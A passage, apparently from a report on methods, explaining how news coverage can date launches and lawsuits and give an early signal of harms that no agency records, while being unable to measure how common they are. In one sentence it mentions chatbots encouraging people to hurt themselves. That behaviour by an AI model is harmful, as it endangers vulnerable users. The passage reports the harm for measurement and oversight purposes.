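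Most of the problems with trends disappear when news data is used to date and trace individual events. If 50 outlets report the same launch, nearly all of them agree on the date, and the extra copies make it easier to confirm. Lawsuits are also easy to date and trace, because a good article names the court and the parties, so a reader can look up the filing.

News can also be the first sign of harms that no agency counts. No official register lists the people whom chatbots have encouraged to hurt themselves, or the small news sites that lost most of their readers when a search engine changed its algorithm. Alphabet never mentioned the lost readers in its filings. A handful of such articles can give a regulator enough reason to ask companies for their logs, or to start a register that could later be used to calculate a rate, but they cannot establish how common a harm is or whether it is growing.
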